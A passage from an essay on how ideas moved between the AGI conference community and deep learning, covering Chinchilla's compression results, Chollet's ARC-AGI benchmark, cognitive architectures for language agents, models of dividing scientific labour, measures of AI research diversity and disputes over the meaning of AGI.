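| Patches of ImageNet photographs | 43.4% of original size | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Recorded speech | 16.4% of original size | 30.3% (FLAC) |

Chinchilla had trained mostly on text, so it was striking that it compressed pictures and sound better than specialised programs. But the figures exclude the model itself, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Anyone using it to send one gigabyte of photographs would first have to send a file about 140 times larger. Delétang and colleagues reported this as well. Hutter's prize counts the size of the decompressing program, so Chinchilla would lose badly under its rules.

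None of this shows that the theory led anyone to language models. Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, worked out the link between prediction and code length in 1948, and Bengio's early word-predicting networks did not draw on AIXI. Hutter and Legg had a good reason to expect that prediction would achieve a lot, but other people built the systems that proved them right.

The theorists have since contributed to deep-learning research themselves. ML Anthology's bibliography *Legg, Shane* lists 18 publications, the recent ones at mainstream venues such as ICLR and ICML. For one from 2023, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Legg, Hutter, Veness and others trained thousands of networks on tasks that the theory of computation ranks by the kind of memory they need. Transformers often failed on sequences longer than those in training, however much data they had seen. Networks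 with an added stack or tape, on which they could store symbols and read them back, coped with harder tasks. The paper took a question from the theory of computation and presented it to deep-learning researchers in a familiar form, as a large experiment at their own conference.

### From the measure to the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, was at Google when he published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019. Bennett describes Chollet's measure as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's, because both rest on the length of the shortest program. Chollet discussed their definition but thought skill alone was the wrong thing to measure. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by adding training data or building in the answers, so a high score may reflect the developers' intelligence more than the system's.

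He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some averaging and weighting, each task contributes roughly:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1, Chollet's formula gives a higher score to the one that needs less experience. A system that needs experience of 0.2 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while one that needs 1.1 scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, slow learning lowers an agent's score only through the rewards it misses while it learns. Chollet also limited the tasks to those that mean something to people, which avoids the worst problems with tiny abstract environments but makes the result depend on a human choice of tasks. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, his formula can't be calculated exactly,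 because it relies on shortest programs.

The puzzles he published with the paper, now called ARC-AGI, made the idea usable. Each one shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Solvers need only basic knowledge, such as how to count and that objects persist. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practising on old ones helps less than it does for most tests. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal by acting. In this respect it is closer than the original puzzles to Legg and Hutter's model of agents acting in environments.

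Models improved on both recent versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark faster than almost anyone expected. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment in the third version and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent. The November 2026 figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

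| Test | Earlier score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | | 100% |

The last two rows differ by 30 points even though the model is the same, which makes it hard to give a single number for the model's intelligence. By Chollet's reasoning, whatever engineers put into an adapted setup might count as prior knowledge and reduce the credit the model gets. It might equally just let the model use abilities that the standard setup obstructs. But even a score of 70.3 per cent is a very large rise in eight months on a test designed to resist preparation.

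ARC is the clearest case of an idea from the AGI side changing what deep-learning companies did. They competed on its puzzles and advertised their scores. The idea reached them through a published paper and a public test, without the companies having to hire a theorist. It is less clear how much of the idea Chollet owed to Legg and Hutter, since he also drew heavily on psychology.

### Architectures for agents that use language

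Cognitive architectures also reached deep learning through "agents", programs that call a language model repeatedly, let it use tools and keep notes for it. By 2023 there were dozens of these programs but no common vocabulary for describing them. Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths, all at Princeton, borrowed a vocabulary from the tradition of the cognitive architecture Soar in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023).

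They started from Soar's if-then rules, which have the form "if the situation contains X, do Y". A language model takes a text X and produces a continuation Y with some probability, so they suggested thinking of it as a huge store of probabilistic rules that nobody had to write. Soar needs a fixed procedure to decide which rule to apply next, and a language model needs something similar around it.

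| Part | In an agent built on a language model |
|---|---|
| Working memory | What the agent is dealing with now, including its current goal |
| Episodic memory | Records of what happened earlier |
| Semantic memory | Facts about the world |
| Procedural memory | The model's weights and the agent's program code |
| Decision cycle | Propose possible actions, evaluate them, choose one, carry it out |

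Soar's designers would recognise nearly every line of the framework, but it mostly described agents that already existed. The people who built those agents had often arrived at the same parts by trial and error. For example, a designer whose agent forgets what it did an hour ago can see that it needs a memory without ever having heard of Soar.

Yao's own work is better evidence that deep-learning researchers drew directly on early AI. He and some of the same colleagues had devised "Tree of Thoughts", in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, evaluates them and backs out of the bad ones. They took the idea of searching through a tree of partial solutions from Newell and Simon's work of the 1950s. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding this external search to GPT-4 raised its success rate on a number puzzle from 4 to 74 per cent. GPT-4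 is long out of date, and later models learned to do much of this searching within their own written reasoning.

Qureshi and colleagues also describe a "society of mind" made of language models, in which specialised agents talk to one another in ordinary language. The name and the idea come from Marvin Minsky, who pictured the mind as a collection of simple agents, none of them intelligent on its own. Schmidhuber's group proposed the language-model version in 2023, so this idea also crossed between the communities through someone who had worked in both.

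The AGI conference deserves only part of the credit for this, because Sumers and his colleagues could have learned about Soar and Minsky's theory without reading the conference's proceedings. But AGI researchers kept working on the subject through years when machine-learning researchers had little interest in it.

### Deep-learning researchers at the AGI conference

Several prominent machine-learning researchers spoke at the AGI conference. Sutton gave a keynote in Lugano in March 2010 on how a machine might learn predictive knowledge at a human level. Peter Norvig gave opening remarks in 2011, when Google hosted the conference at its headquarters. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three people most responsible for deep learning, gave a keynote called "Deep Learning for AI" in Quebec City on 2 August 2014, less than two years after AlexNet.

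Bengio's visit was also convenient, because he lived in Montreal and AAAI's main conference had met in Quebec City that same week. This fits the pattern of the earlier years, when researchers mostly went where their colleagues already were. A keynote is also limited contact, because a speaker can give a talk and leave without reading any of the proceedings.

The guests were also unrepresentative of deep learning. AGI Society's *The AGI Conference Series* lists Bengio, Sutton, Norvig, Schmidhuber, Chollet and Gary Marcus among its past speakers. Marcus has been one of deep learning's most persistent critics, Chollet long doubted that larger language models would lead to general intelligence, and Sutton has called them a dead end. Hearing these three could have strengthened participants' belief that the mainstream was on the wrong track.

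The programme for AGI-25, held in Reykjavík in August 2025, was similar. AGI Conference lists 12 keynote speakers, and only one, Tatiana Shavrina, a research manager at Meta, came from a leading developer of language models. Sutton returned after 15 years, and the biologist Michael Levin also spoke. Five others came from the AGI community: Goertzel, Thórisson, Joscha Bach, Bennett and Leonard Eberding, a doctoral student at Thórisson's institute.

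AGI-26 met in San Francisco from 27 to 31 July 2026, close to the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its organisers listed 16 people, including Bengio, Sutton, Norvig and Chollet, under the heading "The People Who Defined AGI". The text below the list describes many of them as people the series has welcomed over the years, so the list is not evidence that Bengio or Norvig returned in 2026.

Papers would be a better guide than keynotes to deep learning's place in the community, because they reflect what participants work on, but there appears to be no published count of how many AGI-25 or AGI-26 papers use or study it. Titles would be an even less reliable guide than for the early conferences, since a paper on planning or memory may now rely on a language model without mentioning it in the title. Bennett's survey shows that deep learning had become an ordinary topic in the community by 2025.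 He organises it around Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually outperform others, and he discusses OpenAI's o3 alongside NARS.

### Language models inside Hyperon

Goertzel's team built neural networks into OpenCog Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. Hyperon combines them with a probabilistic logic and a "metagraph", a store of knowledge in which links can connect other links as well as concepts. Representing a statement such as "Anna doubts that the shop is open" requires a link to another link, because Anna's doubt is about a relation rather than a thing. Bennett describes the system as modular enough to incorporate new techniques as they appear.

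Goertzel argued in a 2023 paper that language models could not reach human-level AGI on their own but could be a significant part of a system that did. His colleagues wrote a software library, MeTTa-Motto, that lets programs in Hyperon's programming language call a language model. For example, a program can use the model to turn an English sentence into logical statements, then reason about those statements separately.

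This is much the same division of labour that Goertzel planned for DeSTIN in 2011, with a network at the edge of the system and logic at the centre. Networks have become far more capable since then. A present-day model that can prove theorems needs a separate reasoning engine less than a vision network did, so Goertzel's team now has to show that the logic adds something the model can't do by itself. If the team fails, language models could still be useful to Hyperon, but the logic at the centre would contribute little.

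Deep learning spread to the AGI community without anyone changing jobs. Goertzel's programmers could rent or download a model that someone else had trained at great expense, and use it the same day. Nobody could download and use AIXI in this way, and few people outside Goertzel's circle had a reason to use OpenCog.

### Papers or people?

In the opposite direction, from AGI research to deep learning, many of the ideas travelled with people.

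| Person | Earlier work on AGI | Later employer | Work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Measure of intelligence, with Hutter | DeepMind | Atari agent; *Levels of AGI* |
| Joel Veness | Approximations of AIXI and of the measure | DeepMind | Atari agent; compression |
| Marcus Hutter | AIXI | DeepMind | Compression; limits of ideal agents |
| Jan Leike | Weaknesses of AIXI, with Hutter | DeepMind, OpenAI, then Anthropic | Learning from human preferences |
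| Moshe Looks | Evolutionary program search for Goertzel's Novamente | Google | Neural networks that change shape with each input |

Four of the five crossed over through Hutter's theory, and three of those settled at DeepMind, which his former student Legg had helped to found. Legg's position meant that people who studied ideal agents could work there, and that colleagues who would never have looked up an AGI paper might hear about the theory in conversation. Nobody who had built NARS or OpenCog held a similar position at a leading laboratory. This difference may explain the lopsided reference list in DeepMind's report on AGI better than any judgement about which ideas were sound.

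Leike's case suggests that people may bring a way of posing problems from one group to the other. In 2017 he and Legg co-wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. OpenAI later used the approach to train ChatGPT. The method uses none of AIXI's mathematics, but AIXI assumes that the agent is given a reward, and researchers who had spent years on that theory were well placed to notice that most human purposes don't come with one.

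Moshe Looks moved into deep learning without bringing his earlier work with him. He had designed MOSES, the method that Goertzel's systems used to evolve small programs. At Google he worked on neural networks, and published a paper on them with Norvig and others in 2017, while MOSES stayed with OpenCog. An employer can hire a researcher for general ability and have no interest in that researcher's earlier work.

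The ideas that crossed over through papers could be used on their own. Deep-learning researchers could use ARC without sharing Chollet's views on intelligence, and could organise an agent with the Princeton group's scheme without running Soar. Both ideas also came from authors who already worked with neural networks and knew what their readers would want.

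## How do such divides shape a field, and what did this one do?

Few ideas crossed between the two groups, and a handful of people carried many of those that did. Whether that was bad for AI depends partly on whether researchers make more progress by all working on the most promising method or by dividing their efforts among several. Philosophers of science have built simple models of this choice, and others have measured how varied AI research is.

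### Dividing the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked for this molecule, so they haven't found its structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but some of them should have built models in case X-rays failed.

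Suppose ten researchers can split between methods A and B. Each extra person helps method A less than the one before, so A loses little if two people move to B.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The last column is calculated as if the methods succeed or fail independently. With eight people on A and two on B, both methods fail with probability 0.32 × 0.85 = 0.272, so at least one works with probability 0.728. To keep his algebra simple, Kitcher assumed instead that the methods could not both work. The chance that one of them works is then the sum of their separate chances, 0.83, which makes the case for splitting stronger.

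Nobody in this example has a good scientific reason to volunteer for B, because A is better. Kitcher suggested that ambition could give someone a reason. Suppose there is a prize, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten work on A, each has a chance of 0.70 ÷ 10, or 7 per cent. Someone who moves to B alone has a better chance, 8 per cent. A second person would get 0.15 ÷ 2, or 7.5 per cent, on B but 0.69 ÷ 9, about 7.7 per cent, by staying on A, so nobody follows. The group is better off with one person on B than with none, though two would be better still.

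Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. A lone researcher gains nothing by leaving method A for one of these, even if five people who left together would succeed. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole team at once.

CIFAR's programme did something similar for neural networks by letting a small group pursue one method together at a time when students had good reason to avoid it. There may have been as many AGI conference researchers, but they split up among NARS, OpenCog, LIDA and many other designs. If a design for a whole mind needs a critical mass of researchers, their problem may have been too much diversity.

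### Sharing results

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how good each method is, but real researchers have to find out, partly from one another's results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a model to examine how much they should share. In its example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each starts with a degree of belief that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment looks more promising.

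So only the two optimists, C and D, test the new treatment. It really is better, but both get disappointing results. Each result had a 0.4 chance if the new treatment was better and a 0.6 chance if it was worse. By Bayes's rule, anyone who hears of one such result should multiply their odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing only their own result | After seeing both results |
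|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 (no test) | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 (no test) | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

When everyone hears both results, all four beliefs fall below a half, so nobody tries the new treatment again or discovers the mistake. If D had not heard C's result, D would have run another trial and might have corrected the error. Such bad luck isn't rare, since the probability of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

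Zollman then simulated larger groups on a computer, running 10,000 simulations for each arrangement. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in another they saw everyone's. The rings took longer to settle but more often settled on the better treatment, because misleading results reached only a few people at a time. Good results spread slowly for the same reason. The researchers still needed some connection. In four of the five most reliable arrangements of six people, removing any single link would have split the group in two, but Zollman did not recommend using so few links.

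*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that sharing less helped under narrower conditions than it had seemed. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

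Larger groups didn't need the protection either. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, and the ring found it in all of them. But the connected group took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the ring.

Sharing less therefore helps only when the options are nearly equal, the researchers are few and each round brings little data. Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies even then. Stubborn researchers can keep testing the less promising option, or everyone can demand more evidence before giving up on a theory, and neither remedy requires anyone to ignore good data. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changes several of Zollman's assumptions and also finds that the effect of connecting researchers depends heavily on context.

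In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that diversity matters for hard problems but hardly at all for easy ones. He cites several laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes solved problems better when their members saw less of one another's work. He lists ignoring certain subcommunities as one way to preserve diversity, but warns that such methods slow agreement and may polarise a field.

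The review also describes how sensible people can follow each other into a mistake when they see only one another's choices. Suppose a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. You draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your evidence, and the others make red a little more likely. You say red, and so does everyone after you, even if the bag is mostly blue. A student in 2007 who saw that respected departments avoided both neural networks and AGI was in a similar position, because they couldn't tell how many of those departments had examined the evidence themselves.

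Choosing a route to general intelligence was a hard problem in the sense these models use, because in 2007 few people were working on it and they had little relevant data. Choosing a method for recognising photographs became easy in 2012, because AlexNet won so clearly. If the models apply here, researchers were right to unite quickly behind neural networks for vision, but should have stayed divided for longer about general intelligence. Many people may have thought the route to general intelligence was settled because the method for vision was.

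### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, set out to measure whether deep learning was crowding out other approaches. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used an algorithm to find the topics in their abstracts. They then measured diversity in three ways. The simplest was how evenly the papers were spread over the topics. The Rao-Stirling index also takes account of how different the topics are:

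diversity = sum over pairs of topics of (share of one × share of the other × distance between them)

Suppose half of all papers are about one kind of image network and half about another, with a distance of 0.1 between them. The index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. If half are about networks and half about logic, with a distance of 0.9, the index is 0.225, although the papers are split just as evenly. The remaining measure, devised by the economist Martin Weitzman, depends only on the distances, not on each topic's share of papers. By that standard, a few papers a year on unfashionable designs can keep a field diverse even if hardly anyone reads them.

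Klinger and colleagues concluded that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Stagnation is milder than "narrowing", but it is surprising in a field growing so fast that 94 per cent of the AI papers in their collection dated from after 2012. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic research, and more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on ethics and on uses in health.

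Two studies from November 2026 give further evidence of concentration. In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals into 150 topics. They measured inequality between the topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics have equal shares and approaches 1 when one topic has nearly everything. Inequality fell from 1990 until about 2012 and then rose. They cautiously suggest that deep learning had begun to overshadow other topics. The leading topic in the early 1990s was the multilayer perceptron, an early type of neural network, so its decline may have contributed to the earlier fall in inequality. Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

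In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures, but for all of computer science. They compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers and gave each pair a distance from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap). Between 2015 and 2025, the average distance between computer science papers fell at an almost constant rate, while the averages for physics and mathematics hardly changed. The fall began well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. They attribute it to researchers gathering around subjects such as deep learning and generative AI.

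The growth of AI alone could explain part of the trend, so the trend doesn't prove that AI research itself narrowed. Suppose two papers from the same area are 0.90 apart and two from different areas are 1.00 apart. If half of all papers are on AI and half are on one other subject, a random pair comes from the same area half the time, and the average distance is 0.95. If AI grows to 80 per cent of the papers, a random pair comes from the same area 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The average then falls to about 0.93, although neither area has become narrower.

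There is decent evidence that AI research became more concentrated after 2012, and weaker evidence about the years since 2021. Concentration is more worrying if the leading method won partly by luck. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, calls one form of this luck the "hardware lottery". As Klinger and colleagues summarise her argument, researchers may adopt an idea not only because it is good but also because it suits the hardware, software and data they happen to have. Deep learning, for example, had to wait a long time for suitable chips. Once it was ahead, it attracted money for more data and better hardware, which increased its lead.

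Klinger and colleagues compare this with the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol car, which became hard to displace once people had adapted to them. They also cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even when society would benefit if some of them continued to develop an alternative.

Hooker's argument fits the AGI projects well, since the same chips were of little help to a program like NARS. But a method that was lucky in its hardware can also be a good method. Neural networks needed the right hardware to perform well, and NARS or OpenCog might not have done as well even with hardware that suited them.

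### The case that the divide did harm

Wang and colleagues also regret an earlier series of separations. In their account, AI and cognitive science both began as attempts to understand minds in general, but AI researchers then retreated into computer science and cognitive scientists into human psychology. Both fields had grown out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and separated from it too. Wang and colleagues lean towards thinking that this was bad for AGI, and say that many ideas from the last years of cybernetics now seem more relevant to them than recent work in either field. They don't name any of those ideas, which makes the claim hard to assess.

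The divide between deep learning and the AGI conferences could have done harm in several ways, most obviously by keeping useful criticism from deep-learning researchers. They might have benefited from Wang's 2006 objections, especially the one about continuous learning. But psychologists had described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and knowing about it did not produce a quick solution, so one more paper on the problem would probably have made little difference.

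Criticism in the other direction, from deep-learning researchers, might have been more useful. If people like LeCun had come to the AGI conferences regularly, they would surely have asked for error rates. A sceptical outsider would have asked the Novamente team, for instance, to run their fetch experiment with and without each part of the design. That might have shown the team early which parts were useful, or persuaded someone else to try them.

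Repeated discoveries are easier to document. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, complain that decades of knowledge about cognitive architectures have become "effectively invisible" to the research programme now driving AGI. They acknowledge exceptions, including the Princeton group's framework for language agents and Wray, Kirk and Laird's catalogue of design patterns that recur in both cognitive architectures and language agents. They object more narrowly that this work helps people build agents but does not affect the field's goals or how it judges success.

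Repeating earlier work probably slowed the development of language agents only modestly. The programmers who gave these agents memories could not have copied Soar's directly, because Soar's designers built its memories around if-then rules. Reading the older work might have saved some months of trial and error, but it could not have supplied the language model that made these agents useful.

The most serious loss would be good approaches that failed only for lack of people and money. Kitcher's idea of critical mass shows how that could happen, because a design that needs a hundred engineers may look worthless while five are working on it. But the divide probably wasn't the main cause of the shortage. After 2012 much of the money came from companies, which paid for what already worked. Even if every deep-learning researcher had read Goertzel's papers, most would still have spent their next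 grant on graphics chips.

### The case that it did little harm, or some good

The simplest defence of concentration is that it worked. In 14 years deep-learning researchers went from sorting photographs to building systems that proved conjectures open for decades. Kitcher's model allows for a method that needs a critical mass of researchers and keeps benefiting from more until everyone available is working on it. In that case, the group does best to put everyone on whichever method has the better prospects. Large language models arguably fit this description. Bengio's early word-predicting networks used much the same idea but were too small to do much, and researchers who had split their computing budget among five approaches might have ended up with five systems that were also too small.

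Acting on this defence a few years earlier would have been disastrous. In 2006 the promising method was the support vector machine, and if everyone had concentrated on it, nobody would have been left to train AlexNet. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives the long neglect of deep learning as an example of researchers sidelining a programme for reasons that later proved wrong. It suggests that the declining diversity of today's AI research may be a sign of the same mistake. The history of deep learning supports putting most people on a method once it works while keeping a few on the others, much as in the example with ten researchers.

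Isolation may have helped keep other approaches going. At the AGI conferences, Wang and Goertzel could publish a design for a whole mind without beating existing benchmark scores. Publishing would have been harder if machine-learning conferences had been their only outlet, because reviewers there came to expect benchmark results, as Koch and Peterson describe.

Zollman's model only partly supports this argument. His isolated researchers persist with an option because they haven't heard about its poor results. Wang had heard how well deep learning was doing, wrote about its weaknesses and carried on with NARS. He was one of the stubborn researchers Rosenstock and colleagues recommend, and he could have been just as stubborn at NeurIPS if reviewers there had accepted his papers. In Zollman's model, an isolated group's good results also reach everyone eventually. Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber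 helped the theory of ideal agents reach deep-learning researchers, but the builders of the architectures had no one comparable.

An approach that never becomes dominant can still supply a useful part of a system. Klinger and colleagues give the example of tree search in AlphaGo, and argue that a more uniform field would have fewer ideas to combine in this way. This is a fair argument for diversity, but it does not support isolation, because DeepMind's engineers had to know about tree search to use it. Tree search was also standard in mainstream AI, so they did not need the AGI conference community to preserve it.

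To judge whether the divide helped or hurt AI overall, we would have to know how the field would have developed without it, and history offers only one rough comparison. Legg co-founded DeepMind, which employed several people from Hutter's circle. OpenAI's early research came more directly from Hinton's school, through his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder. Both became leading laboratories, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so close ties to the AGI community evidently weren't necessary for success. But the comparison is weak because the two companies read each other's papers and hired each other's staff. It also can't be used to judge the AGI community's architectures, because neither company built its main systems on one. Whether NARS and OpenCog lost on their merits depends on how they would have done in the 2010s with chips designed for symbolic reasoning and a few hundred engineers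 on each project.

### Who decides what AGI means?

The AGI community fairly clearly lost control of its own name. Wang complains that people now equate AGI with language models, and the February 2026 version of his guide lists four possible meanings of "general".

| A general system can ... | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| solve every problem | None | Critics attack this version, but no AGI project has adopted it |
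| solve every problem that people can solve | Language models | It makes people the standard and considers only behaviour |
| solve every computable problem | AIXI | No computer can run such a system |
| try every problem it can represent | NARS | It is vague, and such a system may not behave like a person |

Wang includes the language model ChatGPT in his list of representative AGI projects, along with Cyc and AIXI. In his view, each meaning apart from the first has its own value and none can replace the others. An announcement that AGI has arrived is therefore only a personal opinion, because there is no agreed definition to check it against.

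Wang's complaint is reasonable, but his own community has no better claim to the term than the companies do. OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, is closer than Wang's to what Gubrud meant in 1997, when he had industrial and military jobs in mind.

Wang notes that some researchers consider the vagueness of the term "AGI" "a feature, not a bug" and believe that AGI already exists. Subasioglu and Subasioglu discuss an article in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues, who argued that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues based this on increasingly demanding performance tests, and admitted that nobody can explain in detail how the models' abilities arose.

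Subasioglu and Subasioglu reply that a test score mixes up a system's capacity to learn with what it met in training. An intelligent adult may fail a test on an unfamiliar subject, and a model may pass one because the answers were in its training data. This is a good objection to many older tests, but a weak one to a new proof of an open conjecture, because the proof could not have been in the training data. They also pointed to low scores on ARC-AGI-2, but later models have made that evidence out of date. They further object that definitions based on performance don't explain what to build. That is true, but a definition of flight is useful for deciding whether an aeroplane has flown, even though it doesn't explain how to build one.

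Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal. They argue that sharing a word creates an illusion of agreement, which discourages people from discussing what the goal should be. They contrast OpenAI's public definition with press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. A very good advertising system could generate that much profit even if it could do little else.

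Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that talk of AGI makes it easier to exclude people. A system that is supposed to do everything for everyone will affect many communities that have no say in its design. Its builders claim to be reproducing human intelligence but often ignore what psychologists and cognitive scientists have learned about it. Few universities can afford the computing power to take part. They recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing a wider range of approaches, dividing computing power more evenly among those approaches, and giving more disciplines and communities a say.

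AGI conference researchers would welcome the recommendation about approaches, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence for leaving out the values behind any such definition. Calling one agent more intelligent than another is partly a judgement about which abilities are worth having, and a formula can make that judgement look purely technical.

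Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that better definitions of AGI would solve the problem. They think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it promises a single vision for the whole field, which is hard to reconcile with pursuing many goals at once. They also expect "intelligence" and "generality" to attract hype however carefully researchers define them. But they consider Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* a serious attempt at a better definition, because it separates several disagreements that people usually conflate, and they admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids their objections.

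The AGI conferences are a partial counterexample. Since 2008, people with incompatible theories of intelligence have met there under one name without agreeing on a definition or converging on a method, so the goal alone evidently doesn't force researchers into uniformity. The evidence for exclusion is also stronger for AI in general than for AGI in particular. One of the cases that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, image software that labelled Black people as gorillas, dates from 2015 and involved an ordinary classifier. They suggest that if people insist on a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, but this is at least as vague as AGI, and companies building AGI already say they are doing it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also propose sharing out computing power, which would probably change much more than giving up the word "AGI", because a company can rename its goal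 without giving anyone else the means to try a different method.
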